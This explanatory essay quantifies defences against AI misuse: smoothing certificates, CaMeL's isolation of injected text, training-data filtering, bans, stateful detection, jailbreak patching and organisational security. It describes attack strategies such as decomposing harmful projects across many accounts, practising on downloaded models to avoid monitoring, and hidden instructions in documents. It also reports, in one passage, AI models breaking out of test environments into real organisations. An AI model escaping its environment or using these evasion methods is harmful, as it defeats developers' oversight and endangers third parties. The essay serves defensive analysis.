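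A defence that stops every attack in a test may still fail against later ones. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed in all 200 attempts, while attacks through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 110 web-browsing scenarios with ten attempts each. By the rule of three, up to 2.7% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable. Anthropic had also developed those attacks against an older model and had not adapted them to the new safeguards.

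### Certifying a verdict by voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee for classifiers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved exactly how strong that guarantee is in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. They worked with images, where an attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice.

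The defender makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common label. Let σ be the strength of the noise, p_A the share of noisy copies that get the winning label, and p_B the share that get the runner-up. No change to the image smaller than

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can then change the winning label. R is the certified radius, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

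The proof works because a small change to the image barely moves the cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote can't shift far, whatever the classifier does. In the worst case, a change of size d lowers the winner's share from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). If σ is 0.25 and the winner has 90% of the votes, a change of size 0.25 leaves it with at least 61%, which is still a majority. The certified radius in this example is 0.32, and it would be 0.58 if the winner had 99% of the votes.

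An attacker may try every possible change within that radius without ever altering the winning label. But the guarantee covers only the images whose vote is decisive enough, and stronger noise makes the classifier less accurate. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues got these results:

| Certified radius | Photographs labelled correctly with a certificate | Photographs labelled correctly without an attack |
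|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 44% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

At a radius of 0.5, about half of the photographs have no useful certificate, and an attacker who can choose the photograph will choose one of those. The radius is also tiny. A change of that size could alter one colour value by half its range, or all 150,000 values in the image by about a third of one of the 255 brightness steps.

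The vote is only an estimate, because the defender can test only a finite number of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of issuing a wrong certificate. Even a unanimous vote of that size shows only that p_A is at least 99.993%, which limits the radius to 3.8σ. If the defender draws new noise for every attempt and accepts a 0.1% error each time, retrying helps the attacker again, with up to a 63% chance of at least one wrong verdict in 1,000 attempts. The defender can reduce the permitted error from one in 1,000 to one in a billion, and still certify the same radius from a unanimous vote, by using only three times as many copies.

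### Why the certificate doesn't cover a reworded request

Text has no equivalent of a slight change in brightness, but researchers have adapted the idea to edits of a few characters or words. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) deals with attackers who add a string of gibberish to the end of a harmful request. The defence deletes the last word, then the last two and so on up to a limit d, and runs a safety filter on every shortened version as well as on the full prompt. If the attacker added at most d words, one of these versions is exactly the original request. So if the filter would have caught the original, the defence will catch the prompt, however many strings the attacker tries. (The method actually counts tokens, the short pieces of text that models process.)

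The guarantee is only as strong as the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests. The defence needs up to d + 1 checks per prompt, and it blocks a harmless prompt if the filter wrongly flags any shortened version of it.

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) is closer to the original voting method. It randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the model's responses. Its guarantee assumes that changing a certain number of characters will break the attack. That assumption is reasonable for a fragile string of gibberish but much less reasonable for a fluent request, which usually keeps its meaning after a few typing errors. Hughes and colleagues' best-of-N prompts worked even though they were already full of random changes.

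The number of characters changed is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Changing "can" to "can't" adds two characters and reverses a sentence, while translating the sentence into French changes nearly all of it and keeps the meaning. A certificate wide enough to cover every rewording of a harmful request would also cover many harmless requests, and the defence would have to give all of them the same verdict. Smoothing therefore protects against an attacker who can make only small edits, but not against one who can type any prompt or write any email to an agent.

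### Keeping strangers' text out of the agent's decisions

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Some researchers therefore assume that an attacker will eventually fool the model and design the agent so that a fooled model can't take certain actions.

The simplest way to make a defence hold against any number of attempts is to remove an ability from the agent. An agent that can't send anything out can't leak private files, whatever it reads. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, without human supervision, an agent should have at most two of three properties in any session: it handles untrusted material, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. This rule doesn't prevent all harm. An agent that reads strangers' web pages and can post messages,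 but has no private data, has nothing confidential to leak but could still post something its user would hate. The rule also excludes many tasks people want agents to do, such as answering email.

CaMeL, a system from researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, allows all three properties but controls how information moves between them. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the name of the document. CaMeL handles the task in four steps:

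1. A planning model reads the user's request but never sees the notes. It writes a short program: open the notes, extract an address and a document name, fetch that document and send it to that address.
2. A second model reads the notes and returns the address and the name. This model has no tools, so it can't send or open anything itself.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels every piece of data with where it came from and who may see it.
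4. Before sending the email, the software checks these labels against a security policy. The policy might allow a document to go only to people who already have access to it. In any other case, the software stops and asks the user.

Now suppose an attacker has hidden a line in the notes that tells the agent to send all the user's files to an outside address. The line can't add this step to the program, because the planning model never reads it. The attacker can still fool the second model into returning the outside address instead of Bob's. The labels then stop the email, because the outside address has no permission to receive the document. Separating the two models would not be enough, since the plan already includes sending an email.

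The attacker could rewrite the hidden line a million times and get the same result. This is a stronger kind of protection than that of the 12 defences Nasr and colleagues broke, which depended on a model or filter behaving correctly when attacked.

The guarantee is that outside text can't add actions to the plan, and that no data can flow into an action that the policy forbids. It holds if the user's own request is trustworthy, the software has no exploitable bugs, the labels are correct and the policy forbids the right things. The attack on Bob's document would work if the policy let the agent email anyone, or if a user tired of confirmation requests approved the outside address without reading it.

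Some attacks remain possible even when all these assumptions hold. Hidden text could make the second model choose the wrong document among those Bob may see, or write a false summary of the notes, because neither action breaks the policy. Information can also leak indirectly. If a program loads an outside web page once for every entry in a private list, the owner of the page can count the visits and learn how long the list is.

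CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It also used nearly three times as many tokens. Some of the lost tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a message, such as "do what the email from my landlord asks". CaMeL's planner can't plan those actions because it can't read the email, and letting it do so would expose it to injection again. A loss of seven percentage points seems acceptable for an agent that handles confidential files, although users who mostly need open-ended tasks would lose more.

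### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

CaMeL protects a user from attacks by other people, but it does nothing when the user is the attacker and wants, for example, instructions for a biological weapon. A developer can try to keep the model from ever learning such instructions, because no jailbreak can reveal information the model never learned.

Lucky guesses pose little threat here. If a procedure involves 20 choices with four options each, a model that guesses has about a one in a trillion chance of getting them all right. An attacker who doesn't know the procedure also has no easy way to recognise the correct answer among the wrong ones, unlike someone trying to break through a refusal, who can see when an attempt has worked.

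O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing documents related to biological threats from the training data. They flagged suspicious documents with a list of keywords, then used a classifier to decide which to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training. The filtered models scored close to chance on questions used as a proxy test of dangerous biological knowledge, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities.

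They then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models further on biothreat-related text. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier defences added after the main training could withstand. This resistance matters most for open-weight models, because users can remove their filters or retrain them to stop refusing. Knowledge removed after the main training can be easy to recover. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that training a model on just ten unrelated examples brought back most of the hazardous knowledge that a leading method had apparently erased.

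Filtering has no proof comparable to the one for smoothing. A model can't reveal information it lacks, but the evidence that it lacks the information comes from tests, which can miss things. Filters can also miss documents. Anthropic researchers reported a much smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). Their filter lowered a model's score on questions about weapons of mass destruction from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. By that measure, the model kept about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing.

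Even with a perfect filter, a model can still acquire the knowledge that the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models against an attack using 300 million tokens, only about 0.05% of the 550 billion they trained the models on, so a well-funded attacker could use far more. A more capable model might also work out missing facts from general biology, but a 6.9-billion-parameter model is too weak to test this.

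The easiest way to restore the missing information is to put it in the prompt, which requires no training. When O'Brien and colleagues did this, as a search tool would, the filtered models could use the information. A developer who gives such a model web access therefore has to stop it from finding dangerous documents. If a filter does this, an attacker can try new searches until one gets through, so the protection again depends on the number of attempts.

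Filtering also suits some dangers better than others. Detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous appears in relatively few documents, and most users never need it. Attacking a computer system takes largely the same skills as building and repairing one, so a developer could hardly remove them without making the model worse at programming. Filtering cannot stop a model from writing a threatening letter, because that takes no specialist knowledge.

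## Can the defender limit how many attempts an attacker gets?

Guarantees cover only a few kinds of failure. For the rest, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can see every attempt and cut off the person making them. A defence that fails once in a thousand attempts may be good enough if few attackers get that many.

### A race between success and a ban

Suppose each attempt has a probability p of succeeding and a probability d of getting the account banned. If neither happens, the attacker tries again. The chance of success before a ban is

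p/(p + d).

With p = 0.1% and d = 1%, an attacker has a 9% chance of succeeding before being banned. Without bans, the same attacker would eventually succeed. But an attacker who opens ten accounts has a 61% chance of succeeding on at least one. The table gives results for other values of d, with p = 0.1%.

| Chance of a ban per attempt | Success with 1 account | Success with 10 accounts | Success with 100 accounts | Average number of accounts needed |
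|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 99.9% | >99.9% | 2 |
| 1% | 9% | 61% | >99.9% | 11 |
| 10% | 1% | 9% | 63% | 101 |

An attacker needs 1 + d/p accounts on average. The average number of attempts is 1/p, or 1,000, whatever the value of d. Bans therefore make a determined attacker spread the same average number of attempts over more accounts, and they deter the attacker only through the cost of those extra accounts.

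The defender's aim also changes from blocking every attempt to detecting attempts and making them take more effort. When the chance of detection, d, is much larger than the chance of success, p, doubling d helps about as much as halving p. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this approach to preventing misuse for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI relies on "refusals, blocks, and bans" to hinder attackers, because it expects them to need repeated, tailored help over many steps.

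Banning a user after a harmful answer doesn't undo the answer. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that hundreds of people asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. OpenAI suspended the accounts, but some users had already received step-by-step instructions.

Late bans are more useful against long projects. Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and has a jailbreak that works half the time, and each attempt carries a 1% risk of a ban. The chance of getting all 100 answers from one account is only 14%. However, an attacker who can keep the answers and move to a new account will be banned only twice on average.

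### Detecting a series of related queries

Most filters check each query separately. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed checking a user's history instead, which is called stateful detection. They studied online image classifiers, which attackers can fool by sending thousands of slightly different versions of one picture. The defence stores each user's recent queries and measures how closely a new picture resembles the 50 most similar ones. If the resemblance exceeds a threshold, the service bans the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures.

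Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but they averaged 288 and 6,377 detections per success. The defence detected each attack about once every 51 queries, almost as soon as it had 50 earlier queries to compare. Chen and colleagues then attacked their own defence by disguising the queries to look less alike. The most effective disguise let each account make about 138 queries before detection and succeeded 76% of the time, but the attacker still needed about 97 accounts per success.

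An attacker with only one account could instead spread the queries over time, so that the service deletes the old ones before the new ones arrive. If the service keeps every query for 100 hours, the attack with 97 detections would take more than a year. Storing the queries would cost the service at most 14 cents per user per month. Keeping only a fixed number of the most recent queries works less well, because an attacker can push out the old ones by submitting unrelated pictures. Chen and colleagues estimated that this would cost about $1,500 if the service kept 10,000 queries, compared with $20 for an attack on an undefended service.

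Rate limits also slow an attacker down. With a limit of 100 attempts a day per account, 1,000 attempts take ten days with one account and one day with ten accounts. The delay gives the developer more time to notice the attack and fix the weakness, but it doesn't change the chance of eventual success. The limit has to be low to matter. For example, Google's image service allowed 1,800 queries a minute at the time, enough to finish the faster of the two standard attacks in about eight minutes.

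Later researchers found weaknesses in stateful detection. According to *Blacklight* (2020), the method detects only a small share of an attack's queries, which leaves it vulnerable to an attacker with many accounts. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) adds that harmless queries, such as stills from a security camera, can also look alike.

### Many accounts and harmless-looking requests

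Looking for similar requests works poorly when someone splits a harmful project into requests that look harmless and have little in common. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested a monitor that looks for suspicious clusters across a user's separate conversations. The monitor reduced misuse, but split projects still often got past it.

The task is harder still if the requests come from accounts that the service can't link to each other. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, tested ten defences on 91 harmful tasks that required 365 separate pieces of help. They also collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same kinds of help. A defence was allowed to block at most 1% of these and 0.5% of unrelated requests. All ten defences either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. On kinds of task that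 the defences had not seen, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and every time by the second.

Arithmetic explains much of this result. Each task needs about four pieces of help. If the attacker's requests look exactly like harmless ones, and the defence is allowed to block only 1% of harmless requests, each piece gets through 99% of the time and all four get through about 96% of the time. The attacker can also resend any blocked request from a new account.

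Sun and colleagues also proved that a history of queries can help when ordinary users keep recognisable, long-lived accounts and attackers arrive with new ones, because the service can treat new accounts more strictly. This works against an attacker who follows a fixed plan and never retries, but not against one who can retry and learn from which requests get through. In one experiment, an attacker who learned this way succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who didn't.

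These results assume that attackers can open as many unconnected accounts as they like. Sun and colleagues conclude that a service needs a reliable way to link accounts to people, a cost for opening new accounts, or control over how people use the answers. The race formula supports this conclusion, since needing 11 accounts wouldn't stop an attacker if accounts are free.

### What developers say about bans

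OpenAI tries to stop banned users from coming back. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag accounts and trained staff review the conversations in context. If they find a serious violation, OpenAI may also ban the person's other accounts and try to detect new ones.

Many people use OpenAI's models through other companies' products, and OpenAI identifies each of these users by a code. OpenAI can block a code after suspicious activity related to biology or chemistry, but it relies on the company to stop the blocked user from opening a new account. A company with repeated violations can lose access altogether.

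OpenAI can also restrict an account without banning it. For accounts that it considers higher-risk, GPT-6 Astra refuses most cybersecurity requests that could serve either attack or defence. This lowers p for the account's later attempts, and an innocent user who is wrongly flagged loses some answers but keeps the account.

Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), and another 1.45 million in the second half. It banned 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026). Anthropic also bans accounts for reasons such as signing up from an unsupported location, so the eightfold rise from the second half of 2025 doesn't mean that the number of attackers rose eightfold.

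Bans can also interrupt longer campaigns. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) describes an OpenAI report on people who used ChatGPT to pose as a dating agency, law firms and US officials. OpenAI also banned an account linked to Chinese law enforcement over a covert influence campaign against Japan's prime minister.

Stored conversations also let a developer look for past attacks. According to Kovacs, an editor at SecurityWeek, Anthropic searched recent usage after a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, and found no evidence that anyone had got around its safeguards to obtain truly dangerous content.

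### False bans among a billion users

Even an accurate detector will mostly ban innocent people if malicious users are rare. Suppose 10,000 of a service's billion users are malicious, and the detector bans 99% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. It will ban 9,900 malicious users and about a million innocent ones, so 99% of the bans will be mistakes.

False flags also add up over a user's many messages, just as a judge's mistakes do over many attempts. A service that bans users automatically therefore needs a very low false-flag rate per message, or has to wait for several flags before banning someone.

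Waiting for more flags protects innocent users but gives attackers more attempts. Suppose the detector wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000, and each of a billion innocent users sends 1,000 messages. Each of the attacker's attempts still has a 0.1% chance of succeeding and a 1% chance of being flagged.

| Rule | Innocent users banned | Attacker's chance of success per account |
|---|---|---|
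| Ban after one flag | about 10 million | 9% |
| Ban after three flags | about 165 | 25% |

The three-flag rule is less favorable than it looks, because the figure of 165 assumes that false flags fall on users at random. In practice, they will fall repeatedly on people such as toxicologists and security researchers, whose legitimate work resembles misuse. Requiring more flags doesn't help these users much, so human review and appeals matter.

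Appeals give some idea of how often developers ban users by mistake. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or 11% of those appealed, up from 3% in the previous six months. The 42,000 are only 0.4% of all bans in the period, but most banned users never appealed. If the other bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, there would have been about 1.2 million mistakes. That is probably too high, since innocent people have more reason to appeal, although some will switch to another service instead. Some mistakes are also hard to undo. OpenAI, for example, says it cannot currently unblock an individual user's code.

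### Restricting the riskiest capabilities

A developer can give only approved users access to the most dangerous capabilities, instead of trying to identify and ban malicious users. This makes a banned account much harder to replace.

OpenAI initially planned to limit GPT-6 Astra's advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers, then extend it to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, the ordinary version of Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing code to demonstrate a security flaw, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue access. Anthropic is blocking similar work on Claude Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to "known good actors".

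An attacker can respond by taking over an approved account or misusing a legitimate one. OpenAI includes both cases in its threat model. It also limits what approved users can do, so a stolen account doesn't give an attacker full access. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the tasks in a separate test of arbitrary cyber requests.

Checking identities is difficult at this scale. The US restrictions on Claude Fable 5 described earlier applied only to foreign nationals. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

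### Patching after the first jailbreak

If one attacker's success reveals a new jailbreak, the developer can block it before others use it. A filter that is never updated misses more attacks as new ones appear. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested such a filter on three kinds of disguised request, and the filter detected only 50%, 20% and 12% of them.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well a filter could learn to block six jailbreak methods from one example of each. They trained the filter on up to 1,000 similar jailbreaks per method, written by a language model. Averaged over three models, this cut the success rate of the same methods by a factor of more than 240. It cut the success rate of variants the filter had not seen by a factor of more than 15. The filter refused few additional harmless requests.

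Training without the artificial examples left an average attack success rate of 12% across the original methods and variants. Adding the examples lowered it to about 1.3%. However, Peng and colleagues chose the variants in advance, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when attackers study the patched filter and adapt to it.

A later system shows that rapid patching can work in a real product. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Sangfor updates its filter. Once staff have confirmed a new threat and collected at least 30 examples, AI agents write about 4,000 training examples, check them and retrain the filter. The system adapts to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, while the old manual process took 40 to 90 hours. Over two months, it handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff having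 to take over.

Faster patching helps most against jailbreaks that many people share. Suppose people use a jailbreak 100 times an hour, and the developer has a 1% chance of noticing each use. The developer notices it after about an hour on average. If the patch then takes 20 hours, people can use the jailbreak another 2,000 times, and if it takes 65 hours, they can use it another 6,500 times. If instead one careful person uses the jailbreak once a day, the developer takes an average of 100 days to notice it, so the speed of the patch hardly matters. Patching also can't help if the first answer is enough to cause severe harm, a limit that Peng and colleagues acknowledge.

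Bug bounties, which pay researchers to report weaknesses, can reveal a jailbreak before anyone misuses it. Anthropic accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne and has said it is creating a team to monitor reports around the clock. If nine honest researchers and one attacker are looking for the same jailbreak at the same pace, an honest researcher will find it first 90% of the time. But the attacker may be looking for a different jailbreak, which a patch for the reported one won't block. Peng and colleagues expect this early warning to work best when most people who find jailbreaks are well-meaning and use methods similar to those of attackers.

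Patches can also make a model less useful, as Anthropic's patch for the June jailbreak did for some programmers. A developer that only adds restrictions will gradually block more of its users' legitimate work. Anthropic separately spent several weeks rewriting the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier so that it would block fewer legitimate uses.

### Cheap attempts and unseen practice

AI systems that write and send jailbreaks make attempts cheaper but don't necessarily make accounts cheaper. In the first example, an attacker needs an average of 1,000 attempts and 11 accounts. If each attempt takes $5 worth of a person's time and each account costs $10, the total is $5,110. If a program makes each attempt for one cent, the total falls to $120, of which $110 is for accounts. The main obstacle is then the cost of replacing banned accounts, which will also fall if software can open accounts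 cheaply.

OpenAI uses automated attackers to test its models. For GPT-6 Astra, it reports how often the model withstands every attempt within a given budget, which is the defender's counterpart to ASR@N.

Attackers can also avoid detection by practising on a model they have downloaded. Suppose practice raises the chance of success on the hosted service from 0.1% to 5% per attempt, while the risk of a ban stays at 1% per attempt. The chance of success before a ban then rises from 9% to 83%. The attacker needs an average of 20 attempts on the service instead of 1,000, and most of the work happens on the downloaded model, where the service can't monitor it.

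Chen and colleagues showed how well such practice can work on images. They created misleading pictures using one classifier, then tried them on a second classifier that they had not queried. When any wrong label counted as a success, the pictures fooled the second classifier 59% to 74% of the time, depending on the method. Special training reduced the success rate to between 14% and 16%, about the same as the classifier's error rate on ordinary pictures. These tests favoured the attacker, because both classifiers had learned from the same data.

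An attacker's practice on one language model is less certain to carry over to another. In the leaderboard test described earlier, which tried the same jailbreak combinations on each model, hundreds worked broadly on Grok 4.5, but none did on Claude Fable 5. An attacker who practises on a weak model may therefore learn little about a strong one. Even so, a lack of suspicious activity in the defender's logs doesn't prove that nobody is preparing an attack.

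If the downloaded model can itself give the harmful answer, the attacker doesn't need to contact a hosted service. The developer has no account to ban and no record of failed attempts, and only the attacker's hardware limits the rate of attempts. In the race formula, d is zero, so the attacker will eventually succeed on any request for which p stays above zero. The developer can patch the next version, but attackers can keep the old one and remove any filters that came with it. Any lasting protection has to be in the model before release, as with the training-data filtering described in the previous section.

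## Is an organisation, or an industry, only as secure as its weakest point?

Monitoring and bans protect a hosted model only as long as nobody steals it. Anyone who copied its weights, the numbers that training produces, could run the model elsewhere without those controls. The safeguards therefore also depend on the security of the organisation that runs the model.

A common saying in security is that attackers need to succeed only once, while defenders have to be right every time. This is nearly true of getting into an organisation. But an intruder usually has more to do once inside, and the odds can then favour the defenders.

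### One click among thousands of employees

If a company has 1,000 employees and a deceptive email has an independent 1% chance of fooling each of them, the chance that it fools at least one is 99.996%. To have an even chance that nobody falls for it, the company would have to reduce that 1% to 0.07%.

Real employees often do worse than 1%. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a phishing experiment at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. Phishing emails are made to look as if they come from a trustworthy sender, so that the reader will click a link or give away a password. The hospital sent its staff a fake phishing email in each of eight months in 2023, using ten different messages in all. The data cover 19,789 full-time employees, and clicking the link counted as a failure.

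The share of recipients who clicked ranged from 1.8% for a message about an Outlook password to 30.8% for one about vacation policy. Even the least effective message got about 90 clicks from 4,931 recipients. In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked, and by the end of the eighth month, 56% had clicked at least once.

The average message fooled about 13% of its recipients. If every employee had been equally likely to click, roughly 64% would have done so at least once, which is not far above the actual 56%. So most of the staff could be fooled by some message, and the hospital could not have solved the problem by finding and retraining a small group of careless people.

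The experiment also tested training. The hospital randomly divided employees into five groups. Employees in four groups saw one of four kinds of phishing lesson if they clicked, and those in the fifth saw only an error page. The lessons lowered the failure rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points. For a company with 1,000 employees, that would mean about 17 fewer clicks per email, but more than 100 would remain. Recently completing the hospital's annual security course made no significant difference.

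The effect was small partly because few people studied the lessons. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and fewer than 24% of users formally completed the material. Those who completed interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click on a later message, but Ho and colleagues caution that these users may already have been more careful.

These figures overstate how often real phishing emails get an attacker in. The hospital had set its filters to let the fake emails through, and an attacker often needs the person to do more than click, such as type in a password or open a file. But real attackers can send more than one email a month.

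### The intruder's own odds

Suppose an intruder has fooled one employee and needs five more steps to reach valuable data, such as taking over a more powerful account or crossing into another network. If each step has an independent 20% chance of being detected, the intruder has a 33% chance (0.8^5) of completing all five undetected.

| Chance of detection per step | Unseen after 5 steps | Unseen after 10 steps |
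|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 60% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |

After the first failure, the saying applies to the intruder, who has to get every later step right because the defender needs only one alarm. A company can therefore be fairly secure even if it can't prevent that first failure.

The calculation is optimistic. An alarm is useful only if someone acts on it before the intruder finishes. The steps are also not independent, since an intruder who gains an administrator's powers may be able to switch off the logs that would have revealed the later steps. And an intruder who fails can try again. If each attempt has a 33% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three separate attempts succeeds is 70%.

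Many organisations also have much less than a 20% chance of noticing each step. In 2026, Anthropic found that its models had broken out of test environments and into three real organisations. The Record reports that, according to Anthropic, those organisations had not detected the activity. In August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA described two simulated attacks that had ended very differently. *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* (Geller, 2026) lists problems that keep organisations from spotting attacks, including departments that don't share information, too many separate technologies and blind spots in cloud services.

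### What the first failure gave the attacker

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral said that its AI agents had found a way to Anthropic's meeting transcripts, salary records and internal messages in less than 12 hours. They got in through flaws in other companies' business software. According to Anthropic, Cathedral had already spent several days trying and failing to breach Anthropic's own software (Yildirim, 2026, *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*). Anthropic's own defences mattered less than those of its suppliers, as the saying about the weakest point predicts.

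The rest of the incident fits the saying less well. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held business contacts and some basic account records. It said they had not reached users' conversations, source code or model weights. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its monitoring had caught part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

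This is some evidence that the weights were better protected than the office systems, but it doesn't show that a hostile intruder would have stopped there. Cathedral was looking for flaws to report, and Anthropic claims to have detected only part of what Cathedral did. Stolen messages and personnel records could also make the next deception more convincing.

In another case, the first failure was enough to give outsiders access to Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic wanted to restrict. They got in with the help of information from a data breach. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces that breach to Mercor, a contractor that handles data for AI companies, and from there to a breach at the software supplier LiteLLM. The LiteLLM breach allegedly went back to fake security credentials from one of its suppliers, Delve. Chains like this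 add many weak points that a company can't inspect. If a company has 50 suppliers, each with an independent 2% chance of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach is 64%.

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance shows that a long operation can still succeed. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Futurism's account of Binance's investigation describes months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool, one of Binance's own, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. Months of preparation should give a defender many chances to notice something, but if the chance of detection is only 1% a day, an intruder still has a 40% chance of going unnoticed for 90 days.

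Organisations can also fail together. On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Word of the flaws had leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Five days after the release, SC Media UK reported that attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but that nobody had reported mass exploitation.

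A shared flaw changes the worst year more than the average one. If 1,000 organisations each have an independent 1% chance of a breach every year, about ten will be breached in a typical year, and almost never more than 30. If they all run the same software, and each year there is a 1% chance that attackers use one flaw to break into every organisation, the average is still ten a year. But most years will have no breaches, and a bad year will have 1,000, with all the victims needing help at once.

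Attackers who don't care whom they hit can profit even when their targets share no flaw. Yildirim mentions a Chinese-speaking hacker who reportedly used AI agents to target more than 1,200 business websites over several weeks and broke into more than 100, though more than nine out of ten may have withstood the attack.

### A hardened network for $168

AI could also make the later steps of an intrusion take much less effort. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this on simulated company networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. By December, two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, a much harder network with no deliberately planted way in.

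Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate systems for office work, management and research, each with its own accounts and administrators. Its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators and automatic protection on individual machines. The models started on a machine connected to the network, without a password for any of the company's accounts, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

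| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | succeeded in every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | succeeded in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | never succeeded | – | – |

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the times and costs. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its true success rate under the same conditions is therefore probably at least 78%.

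Those conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse. No security team was watching the network, and neither people nor AI systems responded to alarms. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines meant to stand in the way. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates.

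In other respects, a real company may be easier to attack. Zero Energy had no employees to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that build up in most offices. Zorz adds that a larger budget, better supporting software or human guidance could have improved the models' results.

The test shows what a failed attempt would cost, though it did not measure how often a watchful security team would have caught the models. If each run had a 33% chance of staying unseen, as in the five-step example, and a failed attacker could start again, one unseen success would cost an average of about $510 in computing. Even with a 50% chance of detection at each of the five steps, the average would be only about $5,400. Detection that only ends an attempt is therefore a weak deterrent against an attacker with such a model. The defender also has to find out how the intruder got in and close that route,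 so that the next attempt is harder.

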